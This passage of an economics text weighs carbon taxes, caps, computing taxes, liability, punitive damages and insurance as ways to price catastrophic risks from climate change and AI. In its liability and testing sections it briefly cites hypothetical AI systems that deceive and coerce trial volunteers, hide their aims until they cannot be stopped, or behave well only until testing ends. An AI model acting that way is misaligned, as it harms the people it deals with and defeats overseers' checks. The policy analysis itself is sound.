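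The tax requires an activity that officials can measure, an estimate of the harm from one more unit, and an authority that can collect the money. Climate change meets these conditions better than the other three threats. Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, a tonne does the same harm wherever it is emitted, and most governments already tax fuel. But no authority can tax the whole world. A country that suffered 4 percent of the harm and ignored the harm to other countries would set the tax in the example at $1.60 instead of $40, unless other countries penalised its exports.

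### The social cost of carbon

The right tax on carbon dioxide is the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of all the harm that one more tonne will do. In the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), which collects outside comments on the agency's estimate, the economist Maureen Cropper divides the calculation into four steps. Researchers forecast population, output and emissions, work out how the emissions will change the climate, estimate the net damage, and discount it to the present. They then repeat the calculation with slightly higher emissions. The increase in damage, divided by the number of extra tonnes, is the social cost.

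Much of the harm comes late, so the discount rate has a large effect on the estimated cost of emissions. For a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020, *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists $120 at a discount rate of 2.5 percent, $190 at 2 percent and $340 at 1.5 percent. The central figure of $190 is more than three times an earlier federal estimate of $51, and it still omits many kinds of damage (EPA 2024).

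The 2023 version of Nordhaus's DICE model gives a much lower figure. In *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) put the cost at roughly $50 a tonne if the world follows the best policy and somewhat above $60 if it adopts no new policies. They discount at around 4 percent, and using 2 percent instead removes most of the gap with EPA's estimate. Hogan, citing their work, attributes most of the differences between estimates to discount rates.

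The highest estimates result from larger measured damages rather than from discounting. Bilal and Känzig (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, find that 1°C of warming lowers world output by more than 20 percent in the long run, which implies a social cost of carbon above $1,200 a tonne. Most earlier studies compared countries that had unusually hot years with countries that didn't, which misses any harm that reaches all countries at once. Bilal and Känzig instead used natural changes in global temperature, which are more closely linked to extreme weather than local changes are.

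Their method also has a weakness. The world has only one average temperature each year, so there are few observations, and other global events may have affected output at the same time. The EDHEC Climate Institute, a research centre at a French business school, places the result at the upper end of current estimates and treats global temperature as a broad indicator of climate stress. If the result is even roughly right, free riding matters less than economists usually assume, because a country that suffered a tenth of the harm would have reason to tax its emissions at $120 a tonne even if it counted only the harm to itself.

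Ritchie and Rosado report a median of $103 and a mean of $165 across about 11,500 published estimates. The mean is higher because a minority of estimates are very large. Fat-tailed damages would widen the range further.

### Tipping points and guesses about damage

A tipping point is a level of warming beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself, as when thawing permafrost releases gases that cause more thawing. In *Economic Impacts of Tipping Points in the Climate System* (2021), Dietz, Rising and colleagues combined existing models of eight tipping points and found that together these raise the social cost of carbon by about 25 percent, which would take EPA's figure from $190 to nearly $240. They also found a roughly 10 percent chance that tipping points more than double the social cost of carbon. The average increase is modest partly because some changes, such as the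 melting of ice sheets, take centuries and so count for little after discounting.

Cai, Lenton and Lontzek (2016) found a much larger effect in *Risk of Multiple Interacting Tipping Points Should Encourage Rapid CO2 Emission Reduction*. In their model, tipping points occur at random and one can make another more likely. The social cost of carbon rises almost eightfold, from $15 to $116 a tonne, because a society that dislikes risk will pay a lot to avoid a chain of irreversible losses.

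Robert Pindyck thinks all such figures give a false impression of knowledge. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), he argued that the damage functions, the equations that turn warming into lost output, have no basis in theory or data at high temperatures. DICE-2023, for example, makes damage proportional to the square of warming, but could just as easily have used the cube. With the square, it implies a loss of about 3 percent of output at 3°C and 12 percent at 6°C, a temperature at which no economy has ever operated.

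Pindyck later asked experts how likely climate change was to reduce output by 20 percent or more, and how far emissions would have to fall to prevent that. Dividing the expected loss by the necessary cut gave an average of $200 a tonne or more. The average fell to $80 to $100 when he removed extreme answers and kept only confident experts. This method replaces an invented equation with expert opinions, which nobody can check either.

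None of these estimates directly includes human extinction, which could add roughly $8 a tonne. This figure assumes that the next 2 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide create a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people, in line with Ord's estimate of existential risk from climate change, and that each life is worth $2 million. The expected loss is then $16 trillion. Counting future generations could make it far larger, but the case for a substantial carbon tax does not depend on the risk of extinction.

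### When a cap is better than a tax

A government can cap emissions instead of taxing them. If it knows what reductions will cost, the two policies can produce the same result. In the power station example, a cap of 60,000 tonnes has the same effect as the $40 tax. Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that the policies differ when the government is uncertain about the cost.

Suppose the value to the firm of one more tonne is v + u − cq, where u is the government's error, and the harm from one more tonne is m + bq. The government sets either policy as if u were zero. A cap keeps emissions fixed whatever u turns out to be, although the best level moves by u/(b + c). Under a tax, the firm changes its emissions by u/c, which is too much unless b is zero. The loss to society is (b + c)/2 times the square of the gap between actual and ideal emissions. Subtracting the average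 loss under the tax from the average loss under the cap gives the advantage of the tax:

σ² · (c − b) / (2c²)

where σ² is the average of u². The tax is better if c is greater than b, meaning that the firm's costs change faster than the harm does as emissions change. The cap is better if the harm rises more steeply.

A threshold is the extreme case of steeply rising harm. Suppose the power station's emissions cause an extra $10 million of damage if they exceed 75,000 tonnes, and the government's error follows a bell curve with a spread of $20 a tonne. The losses below are relative to a government that knew the firm's costs and faced no threshold.

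| Policy | Typical emissions, tonnes | Chance of crossing the threshold | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of $40 | 60,000 | 23% | $2.3 million |
| Tax of $66 | 34,000 | 2% | $0.5 million |
| Tax of $87 | 13,000 | 0.1% | $1.0 million |
| Cap of 60,000 | 60,000 | 0 | $0.2 million |
| Cap of 75,000 and tax of $40 | 60,000 | 0 | $0.03 million |

Even the best tax alone, about $66, loses more than twice as much as the cap. A tax high enough to make a crossing unlikely makes the station cut emissions far too much in ordinary years. Combining the two works best, because the cap prevents the disaster while the tax discourages emissions that are cheap to avoid.

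This argument requires the government to know roughly where the threshold is. If the threshold were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 200,000 tonnes, each extra tonne would add a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing $10 million of damage. The expected harm would be $50 per tonne, with no jump at any level, so a tax of $90 would again be the better policy.

For climate change, one year's emissions add little to the carbon dioxide already in the air, so the harm from each extra tonne barely changes over the year. This favours a tax in the short run. A cap on total emissions over several decades makes more sense if scientists can locate a dangerous tipping point.

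### Carbon prices and American policy in 2026

Governments put a direct price on just over 29 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, according to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026). Their 87 pricing policies raised more than $107 billion in 2025. Some are taxes, and others are emissions trading systems, in which a government caps total emissions and lets firms buy and sell permits. The average price is nearly $21 a tonne, twice its level a decade ago. If the 71 percent of emissions without a price are included, the average is about $6.

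Carbon prices also vary widely around the average. Ritchie and Rosado find that less than 0.5 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions face a price above $100 a tonne, while about 5 percent, mostly in Western Europe, face prices of $65 to $90. Most schemes charge less than $10. A price of $10 a tonne raises the price of petrol costing $1.50 a litre by about 2 percent, which drivers would hardly notice among ordinary price changes, while $100 a tonne raises it by around 15 percent. Governments can also repeal carbon prices. H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen* reports that revenue from carbon taxes fell by 20 percent in 2025, largely because Canada abolished its federal fuel charge.

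The United States has no national carbon price, but federal agencies used the social cost of carbon to decide how strict their regulations should be. In May 2025 the White House told them to stop unless a law required it, and expected such cases to be "few to none", according to Argus Media's *White House ends use of carbon cost* (2025). The memo, Clark's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025), repeats President Trump's complaint that the calculation is illogical, politicised and poorly supported by evidence. Pindyck would agree that the evidence is weak. But an agency that leaves climate harm out of its calculation in effect values it at zero, which is harder to defend than any published estimate.

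In February 2026 EPA withdrew its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. On 14 September it repealed most of the standards for power plants and proposed repealing the rest. EPA (2026) estimates that the September repeal will save up to $310 billion. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, an analysis by the research institute Resources for the Future, estimates that the health benefits lost through the power plant repeal are by themselves worth more than twice the savings. For power plants and vehicles together, it estimates that the lost health and climate benefits are worth more than five times the savings. Americans would have received the health benefits, so free riding cannot explain the decision to give them up.

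### Taxing or capping computing power

An AI company also puts outsiders at risk, so in principle the same argument applies. Computing power would be the easiest thing to tax, because training the most capable models takes many specialised chips in large data centres that are hard to hide. A government could instead tax the use of finished systems, but this would miss any danger that arises inside a company before release.

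Setting the rate would be much harder. Suppose one training run has a 1 in 1 million chance of killing all 340 million Americans. At $10 million a life, the tax should be $3.4 billion. If the chance is 1 in 1 billion, it should be $3.4 million. No one can currently measure which probability is closer to the truth. The harm from a unit of computing also depends on how it is used. Hospitals analysing scans could together use as much computing power as a company training a dangerous model, and a uniform tax would charge them the same.

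Tradable permits suit carbon dioxide better than they suit AI, because if companies could trade permits for computing power, one of them might buy most of the supply and train a far more capable model than the government meant to allow. A limit on the size of each training run would prevent that. It would also stop developers who were rich or optimistic enough to pay any likely tax. But nobody knows at what size serious danger begins, and a fixed limit becomes weaker as better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same computing power.

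Making computing more expensive could make AI less safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who compete for a prize and divide their computing power between performance and safety. Performance is p = B · X_p^β and safety is s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ), where X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing power used for each. Safety is measured as the odds against a developer causing a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80 percent chance that it does not cause one. The higher θ is, the harder safety becomes to achieve as performance improves.

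If higher prices led a developer to halve both kinds of spending, s would be multiplied by 2^(θβ−α), so safety improves only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the chance of avoiding disaster starts at 80 percent. With θ = 1.5, the cut raises that chance to about 83 percent, because the less capable system is easier to control. With θ = 0.5, the chance falls to 77 percent, because the loss of safety research matters more. Jensen and colleagues find that the same condition determines whether a price rise improves safety when identical developers choose their best responses to one another.

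Another option is to subsidize computing for selected developers. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy may increase the danger. Helping a developer who is only somewhat more cautious than its rival can also increase the danger, since the rival may cut safety to keep up.

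Jensen and colleagues tested these results numerically for many combinations of inputs but did not prove them. They also assume that developers never enter or leave the race, so the model cannot show whether a tax would improve safety by driving some of them out. A subsidy large enough to eliminate competition would create a different danger by giving one company, or the state behind it, enormous power.

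### Adopting AI gradually

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study a tax on using AI rather than developing it. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may later prove disastrous, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. A disaster seems less likely with each year that passes without one, so society does best to adopt the technology in the least dangerous sectors first and add the others as it learns more.

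In their example, the new technology initially has a 20 percent chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. Output grows by 2 percent a year with the old technology. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it raises growth to 2.6 percent, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent.

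Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a technology's harm grows with its capabilities, so in their model a more productive technology should spread more slowly. At their discount rate of 4 percent, harm that starts at $1 a year has a present value of $71 if it grows by 2.6 percent a year and $500 if it grows by 3.8 percent. Waiting also sacrifices relatively little, since most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future.

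Companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the harm. The tax that corrects this is

τ = μ · λ · η · (δ − γ) · Q / (ρ − g)

In the formula, μ is the chance that a disaster is still to come, λ is its yearly arrival rate if it is coming, and η is the chance that a sector cannot switch back. A disaster does harm to society equal to δ times the technology's quality Q, and the company bears γ times Q of that harm. The discount rate is ρ and the technology's growth rate is g. The table applies the formula to a sector in which a disaster would do harm worth four times output and the company would bear half of it.

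| Years without disaster | Chance that one is still to come | Tax at 2.6% growth, % of output | Tax at 3.8% growth, % of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 71 | 500 |
| 20 | 8% | 30 | 211 |
| 40 | 3% | 12 | 82 |

A tax of 500 percent of output is effectively a ban. The right tax also differs between sectors, and officials may not know enough to set each one. A single tax on every sector cannot stop the wrong sectors from adopting a new technology first. For example, Acemoglu and Lensman note that AI disinformation could be profitable for social media companies while damaging democracy. They suggest a "regulatory sandbox", which lets sectors with low potential harm adopt freely and makes the most dangerous ones wait until a set date. Combining the sandbox with a tax works better than using either alone.

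The case for delay assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed however few sectors use AI. Gans (2024) argues that if regulators learn mainly by watching AI in use, faster adoption may be better because it reveals problems sooner, especially when adoption is easy to reverse. This argument is strong for harms that appear gradually, such as damage to students' learning, but weak for extinction, which would leave nobody to apply the lesson. Acemoglu and Lensman's model does not suit extinction well either, because it assumes that society survives disasters and many sectors recover. A system that escaped control in one laboratory could be just as dangerous even if no other sector had adopted AI.

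### Why nuclear war and totalitarianism offer little to tax

Governments make the decisions that lead to nuclear war, so a tax on nuclear risk would require them to tax themselves. Inspectors can count warheads, but it is unclear how much to tax an additional one, because it might deter an attack or provoke one. Governments could tax companies that sell equipment for enriching uranium, but a single sale to the wrong buyer could do enormous harm, so a ban or a licence makes more sense. Limits on the number of warheads are possible, but rival states have to agree to them and keep to them without a higher authority to enforce them.

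In the case of totalitarianism, the government that collects the tax may be the threat. A democratic government could tax exports of surveillance equipment, but a ruler trying to hold power forever would probably pay. Some policies against other dangers could also help such a ruler. To tax or cap computing power, a state would need records of who owns the most powerful computers and what they do with them, and a later government could use those records to control its opponents.

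## Liability and insurance for catastrophic harm

A tax on a dangerous activity requires officials to estimate its harm in advance, whereas liability law makes whoever caused the harm pay after it happens. Companies that expect to pay have a reason to take precautions without being told which ones. Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability suits AI better than a tax does. Nobody can yet price the danger of building an AI system, but victims can often trace an accident to the company that built it. A tax suits carbon dioxide better, because scientists can estimate the harm from a tonne of it but can't trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Liability can do little to prevent nuclear war or totalitarianism, because no court can make a nuclear-armed state pay for a war, and a dictator controls the courts.

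### Why a company's assets limit its caution

Let x be a company's spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident and L the harm it would do. Society does best when x + p(x) · L is as small as possible, which happens where

1 + p′(x) · L = 0

The total cost of care and expected harm is lowest when one more dollar spent on care reduces expected harm by one dollar. A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes faces the same total cost, so it chooses the same level of care.

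*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that a company may spend too little on safety when the harm it could cause exceeds its assets, A. The company cannot lose more than it has, so it chooses its safety spending, x, to minimise x + p(x) · A, where p(x) is the probability of the harm. Suppose an AI company worth $100 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company acts as if it were $1 billion. A $5 billion safety measure that halved the risk would save society $50 billion on average but the company only $0.5 billion, so the company would not pay for it.

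The table assumes that spending x billion dollars on care divides the 1 percent risk by 1 + x.

| Company's assets | Spending on care | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0 | 1% |
| $400 billion | $1 billion | 0.5% |
| $2.5 trillion | $4 billion | 0.2% |
| $10 trillion | $9 billion | 0.1% |

Only the company worth $10 trillion is as careful as society would like.

These figures apply to strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If courts required $9 billion of care, any company worth more than $2.5 trillion would spend the full amount, because that would free it from liability. Smaller companies would still spend less and risk being held liable. Shavell concludes that negligence reduces the problem, but the rule works only if courts know how much care is enough. Weil prefers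 strict liability for AI because nobody knows how to make very capable systems safe. A negligence rule would require only established safety practices and give companies no reason to look for better ones.

Weil argues in the magazine Noema that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to limit further harm. At $10 million per death, the $100 billion company would reach that point after 10,000 deaths. Liability could not be enforced at all after human extinction, because no victims or courts would remain.

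### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals that risk. The proposal would combine strict liability with punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The court finds that deploying the system also created a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. This expected harm of $2 billion is divided among the victims, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

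*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives Weil's formula for each victim's share:

S = N · (C_P / C_T) · (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, C_P is the victim's own loss, and C_T is the total expected loss from accidents small enough to compensate. E_P is the percentage by which the catastrophic risk falls when precautions cut this victim's expected loss by 1 percent, and E_A is the average of that figure across all such losses. If E_P were 1 for fifty of the hundred victims and 0.2 for the other fifty, the first group would receive $33.3 million each and the second $6.7 million each. Companies would therefore pay most for the accidents whose prevention most reduces the catastrophic risk.

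The $2 billion award matches the expected harm only if a revealing accident is certain to happen. If the chance of one is 10 percent, the award has to be $20 billion to have the same effect. Awards this large can bring back the judgment-proof problem. The $100 billion company with a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm would owe $1 trillion after such an accident, but could pay only a tenth of it. Its expected payment would be $10 billion, which is well below the expected harm of $100 billion but ten times what it would expect to lose without punitive damages. The award would bankrupt the company even if it had halved the risk of catastrophe, so it would gain more by preventing the revealing accident than by making the system somewhat safer.

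Weil accepts that the scheme works poorly if such warnings are unlikely. An AI system that hid its aims until nobody could stop it would give no warning. A court also could not reasonably blame one company for pushing a rival into a reckless release.

Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. American courts award them only for malice or recklessness, and dislike awards many times larger than the compensation. In the clinical trial, the ratio is 200 to 1. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges that no court has based punitive damages on harm that never happened, and considers legislation a more likely route than court rulings.

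Cristian Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that courts' estimates of the risk would vary so much that companies might find lawyers a more reliable investment than safety measures. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk needs an estimate of that risk, and that a jury that has seen a system fail knows more than a regulator who had to decide beforehand. This answers the objection that the odds are unknown, but not that juries' estimates would differ.

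Other critics worry about the cost of strict liability. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, notes that governments have often limited liability for new technologies, including COVID-19 vaccines and rocket launches. Weil would rather subsidise the benefits of AI directly than let companies ignore its harms. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect if it raises their insurance costs by more than the added safety is worth. The economists Chen and Hua find that society can benefit when AI companies have to pay more in damages than the harm caused by ordinary accidents. But they find that liability cannot produce the right amount of research into preventing extreme risks, and that regulation may do better.

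### Testing before release

A government can also require a company to look for harm before the harm grows too large to pay for. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer who can release a system to everyone at once or try it on a small group first.

Suppose a system is worth $100 million to its users, and the developer can charge them all of it. The system has a 10 percent chance of doing $2 billion of harm to the public and is otherwise harmless. The expected harm is $200 million, so an immediate release would be a mistake. With unlimited liability, the developer would expect to pay $200 million and would hold the system back. If damages could not exceed its revenue, the developer would expect to pay only $10 million and would release the system.

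A mandatory test corrects this. If it shows that the system is harmful, the developer withdraws the system, because damages would take all the revenue and the developer would also suffer some of the harm. If the system proves harmless, the developer releases it. Neither decision needs a regulator's permission. In the paper's January 2024 revision, combining mandatory testing with liability is nearly as good as the best possible policy when tests are cheap. Testing without liability is not enough, because the developer would still release systems whose harm fell mostly on others. Regulatory approval without liability also fails, because the developer would choose designs too novel and too risky.

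Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) changed their recommendation in a later version with the same title. They now assume that developers may be more optimistic than the rest of society. A developer who thinks the chance of harm is 1 percent expects to pay only $20 million even with unlimited liability, and so releases the system. The regulator could correct for this with a tax if it knew each developer's beliefs, but developers would have a reason to misreport them. They therefore propose that the regulator decide whether to require a test and, after seeing the results, whether to allow a general release.

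Both versions assume that testing a system on a small group puts few people at risk. But a system capable of escaping human control might escape during the test, or behave well until the test was over.

### How the United States insures nuclear power

Liability insurance could make more money available to victims, but companies have little reason to buy enough of it. For the $100 billion company, full insurance against the $10 trillion loss would cost at least $100 billion, and 99 percent of the premium would cover harm it would never have to pay for. Governments can make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that this tends to encourage care if insurers can observe how careful their customers are. If they can't, it can make customers less careful, because the insurer will pay for the harm.

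The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957, is the best-known example of compulsory insurance against catastrophe. It provides layered coverage for accidents at American nuclear power plants.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | The operator's private insurers | $500 million |
| Industry pool | The operators of all large reactors, after the accident | About $15.8 billion |
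| Further harm | Nobody, unless Congress provides money | No fixed amount |

Nuclear operators pay into the industry pool only after an accident. They would then owe up to $166 million for each of about 95 reactors, in instalments of no more than about $25 million per reactor a year. Together with the insurance each operator buys, the pool provides roughly $16.3 billion, which is also the cap on the industry's liability. Insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and no accident has ever required the pool. In 2024 Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act to the end of 2065.

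The Act covers reactors but not the use of nuclear weapons, and it excludes claims arising from war. A separate part of it protects government contractors, including some that work on weapons, against claims for nuclear accidents.

Critics call the American cap on nuclear operators' liability a subsidy because operators do not pay to insure against larger losses. The Fukushima disaster in Japan cost well over $100 billion, several times the cap. Defenders reply that the government has not had to pay for an accident, and that a bankrupt operator could not pay unlimited damages anyway. The cap is a subsidy compared with a system in which operators could pay for all damage, but the industry's insurance pool may provide more money than victims could collect from a single bankrupt company.

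The size of the subsidy depends on the odds of a very large accident. If accidents cost $100 billion more than the cap and happened once in a million reactor-years, the subsidy would be worth $100,000 per reactor each year. If they happened once in 10,000 reactor-years, it would be worth $10 million. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it at about $22 million in 1990, but other economists corrected this to about $2.3 million in 1998. The Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000 in 2008.

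Weil thinks the Act is a poor model for AI because it is better at compensating victims than at preventing accidents. Regulators know how to make reactors safe, but nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe. Trout views the Act more favourably in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which proposes compulsory insurance and strict liability for AI developers, capped far above what they could pay themselves. With a cap of $1 trillion, insurance for the $100 billion company would cost at least $10 billion, compared with the $1 billion it would expect to lose without insurance. If insurers charged safer companies less, such a cap would encourage more care than ordinary liability does.

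AI companies could also share liability, much as nuclear reactor operators do. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make them jointly pay for catastrophic damages that one company could not cover alone. This would give them a reason to monitor one another. However, five companies worth $100 billion each could together cover only 5% of a $10 trillion loss.

### What insurers need

Insurers depend on losses that are independent of one another. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million because an AI system fails. The expected total loss is $100 million. If the failures are independent, the total will rarely exceed $130 million. If all the businesses use the same AI model and any failure would hit all of them at once, the expected total is still $100 million, but the insurer has a 1 percent chance of owing $10 billion.

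Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, identify dependence on a few AI models as the clearest new problem for insurers. They list other conditions for insurance, including odds and losses that insurers can estimate, a limit on the largest loss, an affordable premium, and accidents that the customer did not cause on purpose. Extreme AI risks do not meet several of these conditions. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains that insurers have no stable record from which to set a price, and that the damage could exceed any one insurer's capital.

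Catastrophe bonds could supply more capital. Investors put up the money in advance and lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests using them for AI but says they cannot replace setting standards and inspecting companies. These bonds, like bets on extinction, would be useless if nobody survived to collect the payout.

Being insured can make a company less careful, but insurance can still improve safety if the insurer's inspections and discounts more than offset this effect. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) thinks this could work for the largest AI developers if the law required them to insure against catastrophes. Trout prefers a specialised insurer that the developers own jointly, and would not let a company use an insurer that it owned alone. A shared insurer would have a reason to inspect all its members,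 because each would pay for the others' accidents. Trout works for a company that insures AI and could gain from such a law.

### Government as insurer of last resort

Trout (2024) proposes that the government act as insurer for uninsurable risks. Developers would pay a fee for each training run above a certain amount of computing power, and the fees could help fund safety research. A public agency would estimate how much harm different disasters would do, and a survey of experts and developers would supply the probabilities. The survey would use the Bayesian truth serum to reward honest answers.

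The government could not pay anyone after extinction either, but the fee could still encourage care, because developers would pay it in advance and could lower it by persuading experts that their systems were safer. For extinction, the fee is a Pigouvian tax with a rate based on a survey of experts, so any error the experts shared would distort the rate. For smaller catastrophes, the fee would fund actual insurance, because the government could compensate victims. Governments tend to help victims of major disasters even when nobody has paid for the protection, so it makes sense to charge the companies that create the risk.

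### Insurers and legislators since 2025

Many insurers have refused to cover AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies by November 2026. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

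Meanwhile, a smaller group of insurers has begun to sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured against declining model performance since 2018, and Armilla launched AI liability cover with backing from the Lloyd's market in April 2025. Leung and colleagues examined 26 policies, endorsements and exclusions and found 14 that advertised cover for some AI risks. Their review relied on insurers' public statements, so the policies may cover less than advertised. These products mostly cover limited business losses, such as those from false answers or deepfake fraud.

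Insurance exclusions can encourage care when a company has enough money to pay for the harm it causes. When it does not, exclusions leave victims without compensation, and no insurer has a reason to inspect the company.

Legislators have done little to fill the gap. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have helped victims obtain evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, sold from 9 December 2026. Victims do not have to prove negligence, but they generally have to show that the product was defective.

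California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, focuses on transparency rather than liability. The research institute LawAI notes that a penalty under the law cannot exceed $1 million, even if over 50 people die or the damage passes $1 billion. Victims can still sue for compensation under other laws. LawAI considers the weaker focus on liability reasonable because it doubts that insurers would do much to reduce the most serious AI risks.

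The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, has drafted a model bill for American states. The bill would make developers of the most advanced systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. But strict liability alone cannot make a developer pay more than it owns.

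## Public goods and treaties that must enforce themselves

Taxes and liability need an authority that can collect money from whoever creates a danger. No authority can collect it from states, so protection against dangers that cross borders depends on what each country does voluntarily and which treaties it chooses to keep. Some kinds of protection are much easier to obtain this way than others, because countries' efforts combine differently.

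### How separate efforts combine

Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) also considered cases where the amount depends on the smallest or largest contribution. Scott Barrett later applied this idea to relations between countries in *Why Cooperate?* (2007) and added mutual restraint, where protection depends on countries not doing something.

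In the table, x is a country's contribution, N is the number of countries and G is the protection that everyone receives. For mutual restraint, p is the chance that a country commits a breach. The formula assumes that a single breach would cause disaster and that breaches are independent, so G is the chance of no breach.

| Kind of public good | Formula | Three countries with values of 2, 5 and 8 | Example |
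|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | G = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N | 15 | Cutting emissions |
| Weakest link | G = min(x₁, x₂, …, x_N) | 2 | Securing nuclear materials |
| Single best effort | G = max(x₁, x₂, …, x_N) | 8 | Deflecting an asteroid |
| Mutual restraint | G = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N) | 86%, if the values are risks in percent | Not using nuclear weapons |

Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions fall short by less under the weakest-link rule than under the usual sum, and by more under the best-effort rule. If similar countries each guard one section of a wall, a country that neglects its section loses the protection of the whole wall, and nobody else can make up for it, so it has little to gain from free riding. Under the best-effort rule, everyone except the largest contributor can stop contributing without reducing the protection. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental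 Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* reports that people's behaviour in laboratory games strongly supported these predictions.

The weakest-link result depends on countries being alike. A poor country may be unable to guard its section even if it wants to. In *Global Public Goods*, Sandler (2023) recommends that richer countries or international institutions help the weakest ones, but points out that each helper would prefer somebody else to pay.

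Barrett is more optimistic than Hirshleifer about public goods that depend on the single best effort. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that applied Barrett's classification to AI, expects asteroid defence to be supplied because at least one country could afford it and would gain even if it paid alone. The two views are compatible, because a large country may well pay for some defence but will choose the amount that suits its own citizens, and a smaller second programme elsewhere would add nothing.

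### Where the four threats belong

Emissions cuts are the standard example of total effort, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so a few small countries can stay out without much effect. *Why Cooperate?* (Anomaly 2009), a review of Barrett's book, gives Monaco as an example and contrasts emissions with polio, which can survive in a single country that fails to eradicate it. But some parts of the climate problem don't fit the total-effort formula. If there is a tipping point, cuts that narrowly fail to prevent it may achieve much less than slightly larger cuts that succeed. And one country could try to cool the whole planet by itself by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, a form of geoengineering that Barrett classifies as a single best effort.

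Barrett treats nuclear non-proliferation and the non-use of nuclear weapons as problems of mutual restraint. Securing nuclear materials is a weakest-link problem, because a thief needs only one badly guarded store. The distinction matters because money and training can help a country that wants to guard its uranium, but they will not persuade a government that wants a bomb to do without one.

How to classify AI is more open to dispute. AI Impacts classifies the technical work of making AI safe as a single best effort, since one country could solve the problem for everyone. It classifies countries' need to refrain from seizing the benefits of very capable AI for themselves as mutual restraint. The single-best-effort label seems right for discovering a safety method but not for using one. If every developer can cause a catastrophe, all of them have to use the method, which makes its use a weakest-link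 problem. Suppose five developers each have a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, which leaves a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. If four of them cut their risk to 0.1 percent, the chance of avoiding a disaster rises to 97.6 percent, and most of the remaining danger comes from the fifth. AI Impacts also assumed that governments would lead the development of AI, but companies lead it today, so a country's restraint now includes its willingness to regulate them.

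Totalitarianism fits the framework least well. Barrett counts the protection of human rights as a global public good because people everywhere suffer when they learn of abuses. Anomaly objects that, by this argument, hiding a massacre would be as good as preventing it. Stopping a regime that might rule the world is a stronger candidate for a global public good, because everyone outside the regime would benefit and nobody could be excluded.

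### The unilateralist's curse

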